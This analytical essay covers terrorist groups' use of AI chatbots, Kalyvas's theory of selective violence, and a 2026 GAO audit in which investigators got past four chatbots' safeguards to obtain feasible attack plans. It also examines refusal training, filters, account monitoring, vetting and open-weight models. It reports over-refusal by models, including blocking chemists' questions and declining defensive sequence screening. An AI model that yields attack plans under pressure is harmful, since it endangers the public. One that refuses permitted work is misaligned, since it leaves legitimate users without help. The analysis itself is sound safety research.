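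A former ISWAP commander told Juelich that a chatbot gave detailed answers when asked how to build a bomb. Google disputes that its chatbot gave dangerous help. According to The New York Times' *How terrorist groups are using A.I. to gain an edge in battle*, a company spokesman said its technical experts had reviewed the work and found the responses "neither specific nor detailed enough to result in misuse".

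Both accounts could be right, because an answer that seems detailed to a fighter might strike a specialist as vague. The novices in Hong and colleagues' laboratory trial couldn't reliably spot their chatbots' mistakes. But Boko Haram's bomb makers weren't novices, and a hint that would be useless to a beginner may be enough for someone with years of practice. Google also has an obvious interest in the answer, and its reply covers only one of the six products the teams used. The reply is a reason to doubt the most alarming quotations, but it doesn't show that the movement gained nothing.

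The companies' records could settle some of this, if they still exist and anyone can connect them to the right accounts. Rebecca Hersman, a national security expert, told the Washington Examiner that AI companies, intelligence agencies and researchers each hold part of the evidence. She proposes a centre where officials with security clearance and company representatives could combine it. They could then compare a former member's memory of a chatbot's answer with the answer itself. The centre would also give governments more access to private conversations, so much would depend on who could search them and for what purpose.

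### Kalyvas on why choosing victims is expensive

The political scientist Stathis Kalyvas explained in *The Logic of Violence in Civil War* (2006) why armed groups sometimes take the trouble to choose their victims. He studied violence meant to control civilians, above all by stopping them from helping the enemy. Such violence is selective if the killers choose each victim for something that person did, or supposedly did. It is indiscriminate if they kill people for belonging to a group, such as the residents of a certain village.

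Kalyvas's usage is therefore broader than the legal one, which treats the massacre of a chosen village as an attack directed at civilians.

Selective violence needs local information, because an outsider can't tell by looking who carried a message to the army last week. Kalyvas therefore described selective killing as something armed groups and civilians produce together, since civilians name the victims. Informants often accuse people for private reasons, such as a debt or a quarrel over land, so a group that believes every accusation will end up killing innocent people on its informants' behalf.

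Indiscriminate violence is much cheaper because nobody has to find anything out. Its weakness is that it gives civilians no reason to obey. Suppose that a village has 1,000 people, 20 of whom inform for the army, and that an armed group kills 20 villagers in response:

| How the group chooses | Risk to an informer | Risk to anyone else |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 2% | 2% |
| With good local information (16 of the 20 victims are informers) | 80% | 0.4% |

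The deterrent is the extra risk that a person takes on by informing:

deterrent = P(killed | informs) − P(killed | does not inform)

If the group has good information, informing for the army raises a person's risk of being killed by almost 80 percentage points. If the group kills at random, informing adds no risk, and it even reduces the risk if the army can protect the people who help it. For example, if the army saves half of the informers who would otherwise have died, their risk falls to 1% while their neighbours' stays at 2%. Joining the army's side is then the safest choice, which is the opposite of what the group wanted.

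Kalyvas used this to predict where selective killing happens. A side that fully controls a village has little need to kill, because few people there dare to help the enemy. Where the two sides are equally strong, people are afraid to inform for either, so neither side gets the names it needs. Selective killing should therefore be most common where one side is clearly stronger but not yet secure. Kalyvas tested this mainly against what happened in villages in the Argolid, a region of southern Greece, during the civil war of the 1940s, and the pattern broadly held.

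Evidence from other wars is mixed. *Aerial Bombing and Counterinsurgency in the Vietnam War* (Kocher, Pepinsky and Kalyvas, 2011) found that bombing South Vietnamese hamlets tended to move them towards communist control. But *Does Indiscriminate Violence Incite Insurgent Attacks?* (Lyall, 2009) compared Chechen villages that Russian artillery had shelled with similar ones it had not, and found that insurgent attacks fell more in the shelled villages. Kalyvas had allowed for something like this, because civilians may submit to the stronger side, however badly it treats them, if the weaker side can't protect anyone.

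Boko Haram's history gives the theory some support. In 2013 young men in Maiduguri, the city where the movement began, formed a militia called the Civilian Joint Task Force to hunt Boko Haram members. They knew the neighbourhoods and could recognise people whom soldiers from elsewhere could not. They joined partly out of anger at Boko Haram's killings, but many also feared that the army would treat them as insurgents if they didn't. Indiscriminate violence by both sides probably pushed them to join.

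### Two factions with different attitudes to civilians

Boko Haram split in 2016, partly over the killing of Muslim civilians. Abubakar Shekau, its leader, treated Muslims who lived under the Nigerian government as legitimate targets. The commanders who left to run ISWAP objected and wanted to concentrate on the army. GNET, a research network on extremism and technology, says ISWAP aims to attack the security forces while sparing civilians, but considers complete adherence nearly impossible in practice.

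Kalyvas's theory helps explain the difference without assuming that ISWAP's leaders are kinder. ISWAP tries to govern and tax people around Lake Chad, so it needs farmers and traders to stay and pay. JAS relies more on looting and kidnapping, so it loses less when people flee, although its kidnappers still need to know whose families can pay.

ISWAP's restraint also has limits. In September 2024 it killed at least 170 villagers from Mafa in Yobe state, mostly boys and men, after warning them not to return, according to the Hudson Institute, an American think tank. Kalyvas would call this indiscriminate, because the killers punished a whole community. But unlike killers who choose victims at random, they had first told people how to stay safe. A threat against a village can deter even if those making it don't know who did what, as long as everyone can leave.

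The split is useful for testing whether carelessness affects how a group uses AI. If it does, ISWAP's teams might have spent more effort on telling people apart, while JAS's concentrated on causing more damage. The interviews give this comparison:

| | ISWAP | JAS |
|---|---|---|
| Declared attitude to Muslim civilians | Spare them, with exceptions in practice | Many are legitimate targets |
| Source of AI training | Foreign operatives, some linked to the Islamic State | Other jihadist contacts |
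| Dedicated AI team | Yes | Yes |
| Reported uses | Weapons, tactics, secrecy and review of attacks | The same |

These accounts can't show whether the factions used AI differently. Two quotations seem to fit the expected pattern, one about smaller units from a former ISWAP member and one about stronger explosives from a former JAS commander, but two remarks are very weak evidence, and ISWAP's people asked about bombs as well. With only 27 people divided between the factions, even a large difference could go unnoticed or appear by chance. A proper test would count how many of each faction's questions concerned soldiers and how many concerned civilians.

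The two factions may also have used chatbots in much the same way. Both fight the Nigerian army and each other, and both want weapons that work. If they used chatbots mainly to help with fighting and weapons, their disagreement about civilians wouldn't affect what they asked. JAS's carelessness about civilians gave it no obvious advantage in using AI, because the tasks that former members described didn't require either faction to tell civilians from fighters.

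### Could AI make choosing cheaper?

The claim that careless attackers benefit first assumes that choosing targets will stay difficult. But AI could make it easier, and the largest gains might then go to attackers who want particular victims. Such help would save a great deal of work for someone who wants to kill one informer in a town of 50,000, but not for someone willing to kill anyone in a market, who already has all the information he needs.

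Some specialists expect this to happen. The Combating Terrorism Center at West Point writes that generative AI lets extremists research possible targets "at a level previously unattainable" with ordinary search engines. This is a claim about what the technology allows, and the center does not measure what any group has gained from it. When Hersman discussed Juelich's report, she listed target selection among the ways AI helps terrorists, but the best-known examples from the interviews concern bases, trenches, weapons and unit sizes.

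Boko Haram already learns about its targets by spying, which its factions generally do before they attack, according to ISS's *Boko Haram’s intelligence networks fuel its deadly resurgence*. People who live near a base or in a village can find out things a chatbot can't, such as which farmer spoke to a soldier, because chatbots learn mostly from published text and nobody publishes that. A general-purpose model can't make frightened people talk, though it can help a group understand information it has already collected.

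That makes the argument weak for a group in rural Nigeria and much stronger for a government. States hold tax files, phone records, border records and camera images, and until recently they had far more than officials could read. AI makes this material easier to read, much as it already does for spies sorting through stolen files.

The best-known case of this in war is Israel's Lavender system. For *‘Lavender’*, an investigation for +972 Magazine, Abraham (2024) interviewed six Israeli intelligence officers. They said that early in the Gaza war the system had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants, and that the army knew it was wrong in about 10% of cases. If so, about 3,700 people were wrongly marked. The Israeli military denied using AI to identify terrorists and described Lavender as a database for cross-checking intelligence.

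If the officers' account is accurate, AI let the army produce names with much less work, but it didn't make the violence more restrained. They said that in the first weeks the army accepted 15 or 20 civilian deaths for each junior militant it killed. An army that can name a few hundred enemies may examine each case carefully, but with 37,000 names it can strike more often. Every strike on a home may also kill a family that nobody chose, because limiting a bomb's effects to one person was still as hard as before.

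Kalyvas's theory gives another reason for doubt. Records reflect the grudges and mistakes of the people who supplied them, so a program that learns from accusations may repeat a false one and make it look more objective. People also change their behaviour once they know what attracts suspicion, so informers and fighters may become harder to find while the innocent go on as before. The best information comes from civilians who feel safe enough to give it, which depends on who controls the village.

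But a ruler who mainly wants obedience may not need to choose victims accurately. In the village of 1,000, suppose a program flags 95% of the informers and wrongly flags 5% of everyone else. Of the 68 people it flags, 49 (72%) never informed. No fair court could convict on that basis, but if the ruler killed or imprisoned everyone on the list, an informer's risk would be 95% and anyone else's 5%. That 90-point gap is larger than the one in the table, even though most of the victims would be innocent.

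Violence against suspected informers would deter people only if they understood that informing raised their risk. Villagers would see that 49 of their neighbours had suffered for nothing, and many might reasonably conclude that obedience was no protection. Kalyvas stressed such beliefs because violence that looks random has much the same effect as violence that is random. A secret program makes this worse for the ruler, since nobody outside can tell what it responds to. Imprisoning or questioning someone is reversible in a way that killing isn't, so a government with prisons and police can start with a bad list and correct it over time. Boko Haram has less opportunity to do so because it has few prisons and many enemies.

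## The US audit of four chatbots and the problem of telling users apart

A company that runs a chatbot also has to find a few dangerous users among a great many harmless ones, usually knowing little about them except what they type. In the spring of 2026 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for the US Congress, tested how well four companies were doing this. ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok all produced attack plans that the GAO judged feasible.

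### What the investigators did

GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) responds to a request from Senator Maggie Hassan, who asked how people could misuse commercial AI. After talking to experts, GAO chose two scenarios: a bombing meant to kill many people and an attack on the electrical grid meant to damage the economy. It took the four most used platforms as of April 2026 and randomly assigned two to each scenario. The companies didn't know about the tests. GAO kept its prompts secret and identified the platforms only by letter, so readers can't tell which company's product gave which answers.

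In all four tests, safeguards refused requests, removed information or suspended accounts. The investigators bypassed them and got a plan from each platform in less than 12 hours, though GAO warns that the time could vary with the topic and the user's experience.

GAO judged the plans without carrying them out, by doing its own research, visiting sites and interviewing specialists, including a fire department's bomb squad commander (ABC News, *AI models used to plan 'viable' attack plots in test despite safeguards*, 2026). The specialists thought that the explosives would go off and that the grid attacks would have an effect. But *Senator vows AI hearings after watchdog gets platforms to plan terrorist attacks* (Mascaro, 2026) reports that the site visits also turned up mistakes about the places involved. "Feasible" therefore means that experts thought a plan could work, and GAO did not test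 whether an ordinary person could carry one out.

GAO tested each platform only once, so the audit can't show which chatbot was safest. At the usual 95% confidence level, a single success is compatible with a true success rate as low as 5%. Treating the four tests as samples of a single success rate raises the lowest plausible value to about 47%, because a method that works 47% of the time has about a 5% chance of working four times in a row. The audit is therefore decent evidence that persistent investigators could often get such plans from leading chatbots in the spring of 2026.

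### Faster than what?

According to the summary of GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, the information wasn't new, but the platforms could assemble it into viable plans "within hours, rather than weeks or months". If that is right, the chatbots mostly helped by saving time, since a patient person could have found the same information.

GAO measured the hours the tasks took with AI, but it only estimated the weeks or months they would have taken without it. That estimate may be right, but GAO had no comparison group to check it against. A proper test, like Hong and colleagues' laboratory trial, would have given the same tasks to similar people with only a search engine.

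The error could be in either direction. GAO's investigators do research for a living, so they might have needed only a few days without a chatbot. Someone with no research skills might never have finished without one, and would then gain much more than a few weeks. But that person might also use the chatbot less well than GAO's staff did, or miss its mistakes.

Planning is also only part of an attack. Suppose an attacker needs six weeks to make a plan and another 20 weeks to acquire and prepare everything. If AI reduces the planning to one day, the project takes about 20 weeks instead of 26, a saving of 23%. Aum Shinrikyo, for example, had plenty of plans but ran into difficulties at later stages.

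The time saved could matter more for an attack that needs little preparation. Weeks of research give an angry person time to calm down or a relative time to notice, but an afternoon of planning does not. ABC News reports that, according to authorities, gunmen in Florida and Canada used AI to plan mass shootings. People carried out mass shootings long before chatbots existed, so it is hard to say what AI added. ABC News also mentions users in Yemen who tried and failed to build missiles with one company's model.

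The chatbots in GAO's tests suggested specific targets, whereas Juelich found little sign of such help in interviews with former Boko Haram members. But information about large buildings and public events is easy to find, unlike the name of a village informer. The chatbots' help with targets therefore suits an attacker who doesn't mind which individuals die.

### How the companies replied

According to Mascaro, Anthropic took the finding seriously but said it couldn't verify it. The company did not dispute that a determined tester can get harmful material out of an AI system. Google replied that GAO had tested earlier models. OpenAI acknowledged "the work that remains", and SpaceXAI, which makes Grok, said it was working diligently on the safety of each new model.

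All four said their products had improved since the tests. That is plausible, but only repeating the tests would show by how much. Newer models are also more capable, so a safeguard that fails less often may let through better answers when it does fail.

Anthropic also objected to the comparison between models, according to FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test* (2026). Anthropic is right that the results can't support a ranking, because each model was tested only once, and not all on the same scenario. That doesn't affect GAO's main finding, which is about all four models.

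One company also disagreed with GAO about what to count. It went through more than 300 of GAO's prompts and found that about a third had led to harmless answers, a third to refusals and a third to something safer than what the user had asked for. Kevin Walsh, who directs GAO's audits of information technology, replied that the investigators had still got what they were after. The company was counting requests, while Walsh was counting attackers, who can succeed even when a safeguard handles most requests correctly.

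Hassan is due to chair the Senate's homeland security committee from January 2027 and has promised that one of its first hearings will cover AI risks. Senators could usefully ask the companies for both counts.

### A useful model comes first

A student preparing for an exam, an engineer designing a safer battery and an arsonist may all ask a chatbot why lithium batteries catch fire. A model trained to explain batteries well is useful to all three. Making it useful only to the student and the engineer is a further, harder task, because they differ from the arsonist in what they intend to do with the answer.

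The careless party in this case is a developer that doesn't worry about misuse. It can release its model as soon as the model is useful, while a careful competitor is still building and testing safeguards. The careful company also annoys some paying customers by refusing their requests. An earlier paper by GAO found that developers' incentives mainly favour improving performance over addressing security problems such as malicious use. Good safeguards have some commercial value because they help companies avoid bad publicity, such as news coverage linking their product to a bombing, but customers notice immediately when a chatbot wrongly refuses them.

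Walsh said in a GAO video interview that current technology can't work out "the morals or the cause behind the question". For some requests, better technology won't change that. If the engineer and the arsonist type exactly the same words, a program that has only those words to go on must answer both or refuse both.

Many mistakes happen simply because the program misunderstands a plainly harmless question. Better AI can fix those, but when the wording is ambiguous, the company also needs to know something about the user.

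### A million sensitive requests

Suppose that a company receives 1,000,000 requests on sensitive subjects and that 100 of them are malicious. Its filter stops 95% of the malicious requests and wrongly refuses 1% of the others:

| | Refused | Answered | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| Legitimate | 9,999 | 989,901 | 999,900 |
| Total | 10,094 | 989,906 | 1,000,000 |

More than 99% of the people it refuses are legitimate users, for the same reason that most of the flagged vehicles on the road were harmless. A careful army could not use a weapon that was wrong this often, but an AI company can tolerate far more false positives because a wrongful refusal usually wastes a few minutes and irritates the user.

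The filter refuses about 105 legitimate requests for each malicious one it stops. It is worth having if stopping one malicious request prevents more harm than those 105 refusals cause. That is clearly the case when the request is for help with killing large numbers of people, but when it is for help with minor vandalism, the company would probably do better to answer.

Some wrongful refusals can be harmful, though, as when a closed model refused to help Hugging Face during an attack. The harm is also uneven, because someone who works on a sensitive subject can run into the filter every day while most users never see it.

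### Training models to refuse

The simplest safeguard is to train the model itself to refuse dangerous requests. This needs no second program, and the model can use the whole conversation to judge what someone wants. How well it works varies widely. *RefusalBench* (Weidener and Brkić, 2026) tested 19 leading models on 141 biology prompts, in groups of three that described the task in the same way but differed in risk: one harmless, one borderline and one that could serve good or bad purposes. Refusal rates ranged from 0.1% to 94.6% across the models.

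A high refusal rate doesn't mean that a model is good at telling the prompts apart. A better measure is Youden's J:

J = share of risky requests refused − share of harmless requests refused

A model scores 0 if it refuses everything or answers everything, and a perfect model scores 1. Grok 4.20 had the highest score, 0.787, but ranked only seventh in how much it refused. Claude Opus 4.7's score was 65% lower than those of earlier versions, and it was no better at catching the riskiest prompts. Weidener and Brkić also checked 18 models for cases where the model gave a warning and then helped anyway. Half of them sometimes did this, which a simple count of refusals misses.

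*BioFirewall* (2026) shows the same difference between two models from one company. It asked Claude models to screen biological sequences for hazards and recorded how often they declined. Claude Sonnet 5 declined for 82.8% of the toxins and 37.6% of the harmless sequences, a J of 0.45. Claude Opus 4.8 declined for 76.4% of the toxins and 6.6% of the harmless sequences, a J of 0.70. The smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 never declined. Screening is a defensive task, so declining may be the wrong response even when the sequence is dangerous.

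Part of the trouble may be that models react to alarming words. *BioSecBench-Refusal* (2026) found that refusals depended more on a request's wording than on the biology involved, and that models often refused routine research. It attributes the large differences between companies to a lack of agreement about how much useful research to give up for safety. That seems right, and better training can't settle the question, because two companies with equally good models could still choose different refusal rates if they gave different weight to biologists' lost time.

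### Separate filters

A developer can also run a separate program that reads the model's inputs and outputs and blocks dangerous exchanges. Such a filter can do one job well, and the developer can update it without retraining the model, but it takes extra computing power.

Anthropic has published the most detailed figures. Its *Constitutional Classifiers* describes the first version of its filters, from 2025, which reduced the success rate of attempts to get round the safeguards to 4.4% in automated tests. According to Anthropic's *Next generation Constitutional Classifiers*, these filters needed 23.7% more computing power and refused an additional 0.38% of harmless requests. The newer version adds only about 1% to the computing power needed, and *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), the paper about it, reports that it refuses 0.05% of real traffic. Testers spent more than 1,700 hours attacking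 it, and no single attack got answers to all eight test questions as detailed as those from an unprotected model.

This is very good progress, but nobody would mistake most real requests for dangerous ones. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), the research paper on the first version, found that the filters wrongly blocked 1.5% of the chemistry questions in a general exam set and 26.05% of those in a much harder, graduate-level set. A professional chemist could therefore have one question in four blocked by a filter that hardly anyone else notices.

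The same paper gives some reason to think the problem will shrink. Larger filters that were no easier to get past generally blocked fewer harmless chemistry questions. This suggests that many of the mistakes came from the filters' poor understanding of chemistry, which better AI can fix, rather than from real ambiguity about a question's purpose.

Even measuring these errors is difficult, because people have to decide which requests are harmful. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), about a filter that anyone can download, reports that the filter's smaller version missed 9.5% of harmful items and wrongly flagged 4.3% of harmless ones in an English test. The developers found that most of the apparent misses were harmless items wrongly labelled as harmful, and correcting the labels reduced the miss rate to 3.1%. But 97% of the false alarms were real mistakes by the filter.

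The published rates come from quite different tests, so they can't show which safeguard is best, but they give an idea of the range:

| Safeguard | Tested on | Harmful items stopped | Harmless items refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5's own refusals | Biological sequences | 82.8% | 37.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8's own refusals | Biological sequences | 76.4% | 6.6% |
| HaloGuard, smaller version, before correction | English test set | 90.5% | 4.3% |
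| Anthropic's 2025 filters | Automated attacks; real traffic | 95.6% | 0.38% more than before |
| The same filters | Graduate-level chemistry | Not measured on this set | 26.05% |

At a false-positive rate of 6.6%, the company in the example would refuse about 66,000 legitimate requests instead of 9,999. At 0.05%, it would refuse about 500, and if it still stopped 95 of the malicious requests, 16% of its refusals would be correct. No published figure shows that any filter achieves 0.05% on sensitive requests alone.

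### Watching accounts over time

A single request is often ambiguous, but a company that keeps records can look at an account's whole history. Suppose the proportions in the example also apply to users, so that one in 10,000 is malicious, and that the filter's mistakes are independent. A user flagged once has a 0.9% chance of being malicious. After two flags the chance is 47%, and after three it is 99%.

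In practice, a filter's mistakes aren't independent, because someone like the chemist can trigger it repeatedly with harmless questions. If the filter wrongly flags 26% of a chemist's harmless questions, the chance that he is malicious after three flags in a row is only about 0.5%. A company that suspended everyone after three flags would mostly suspend chemists. A person or a careful AI system has to read the history and work out why the filter flagged the questions. This is slow and means that somebody reads private conversations.

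GAO's investigators had their plans within 12 hours, so a review that takes a week comes too late to withhold the answer, though it can still help the police.

A ban also applies to an account rather than a person, and one account can serve many people, as with Boko Haram's AI teams. The number of bans cannot show how much misuse the monitoring misses or how many innocent users it catches.

### Access for vetted users

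Companies can avoid much of the guesswork by finding out who their users are. *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (2025) proposes that a developer sort the model's answers into categories and restrict some categories to people who have proved, for example, that they work in the relevant field. When the system classifies an answer as restricted with high confidence, it refuses and tells the user what proof is needed. When confidence is lower, it can answer but keep a more detailed record, or have someone review the answer first. The developer can also keep tightening the limits on repeat offenders.

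This reduces false positives. If vetted users send 80% of the legitimate requests in the example and are exempt from the filter, wrongful refusals fall from 9,999 to about 2,000. The company could then use a stricter filter for everyone else. This might also have spared Hugging Face its refusal, if it had already gone through the checks before the attack.

A malicious person could get through the vetting. If five of the 100 malicious requests come from vetted users, all five succeed, and the total number that get through rises from five to about ten. Those five may well come from the most dangerous people. A check of qualifications alone might have let in Aum Shinrikyo's Seiichi Endo. This risk is a reason to keep monitoring vetted users.

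The difficulties listed in the proposal include false positives, proof that is too hard for some legitimate users to obtain, and dangerous knowledge made up of facts that are each needed for harmless work. The last is the hardest to solve. Nobody could sensibly require a licence to learn school chemistry, even though a poisoner needs some of it too. Vetting therefore suits narrow, specialised abilities that few people need. It would have been less useful against GAO's investigators, whose plans relied on information that was already available.

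These safeguards can make up for some of each other's weaknesses. Anthropic told GAO that it uses several layers because it assumes any single protection can fail. But extra layers add much protection only if they fail for different reasons. A filter and a model that both react to the same alarming words will tend to refuse the same chemists and miss the same attackers. Identity checks and account histories add more, because they rely on information that isn't in the request.

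### Models that anyone can download

All four methods depend on the developer keeping some control over the model, which it gives up when it publishes an open-weight model. Trained refusals come with the files, but users can remove them by training the model further. A separate filter works only if whoever runs the model also runs the filter. The developer has no accounts to watch, because the conversations take place on the user's own computer. It could check people's identities before letting them download the files, but anyone who passed the check could give a copy to someone who hadn't been checked.

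GAO's four platforms were therefore the easier case, since their developers could refuse requests, suspend accounts and change the safeguards after hearing the results. A closed model's safeguards can delay an attacker's access to a new ability, but only until an equally capable open-weight model is released. The developer of an open-weight model has to decide before release what to teach it and whether to publish it.

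A school that runs an open-weight model for its pupils can still add a downloadable filter such as HaloGuard to block some of their most harmful requests. But the filter won't stop an attacker who runs the same model at home and has no reason to install it.
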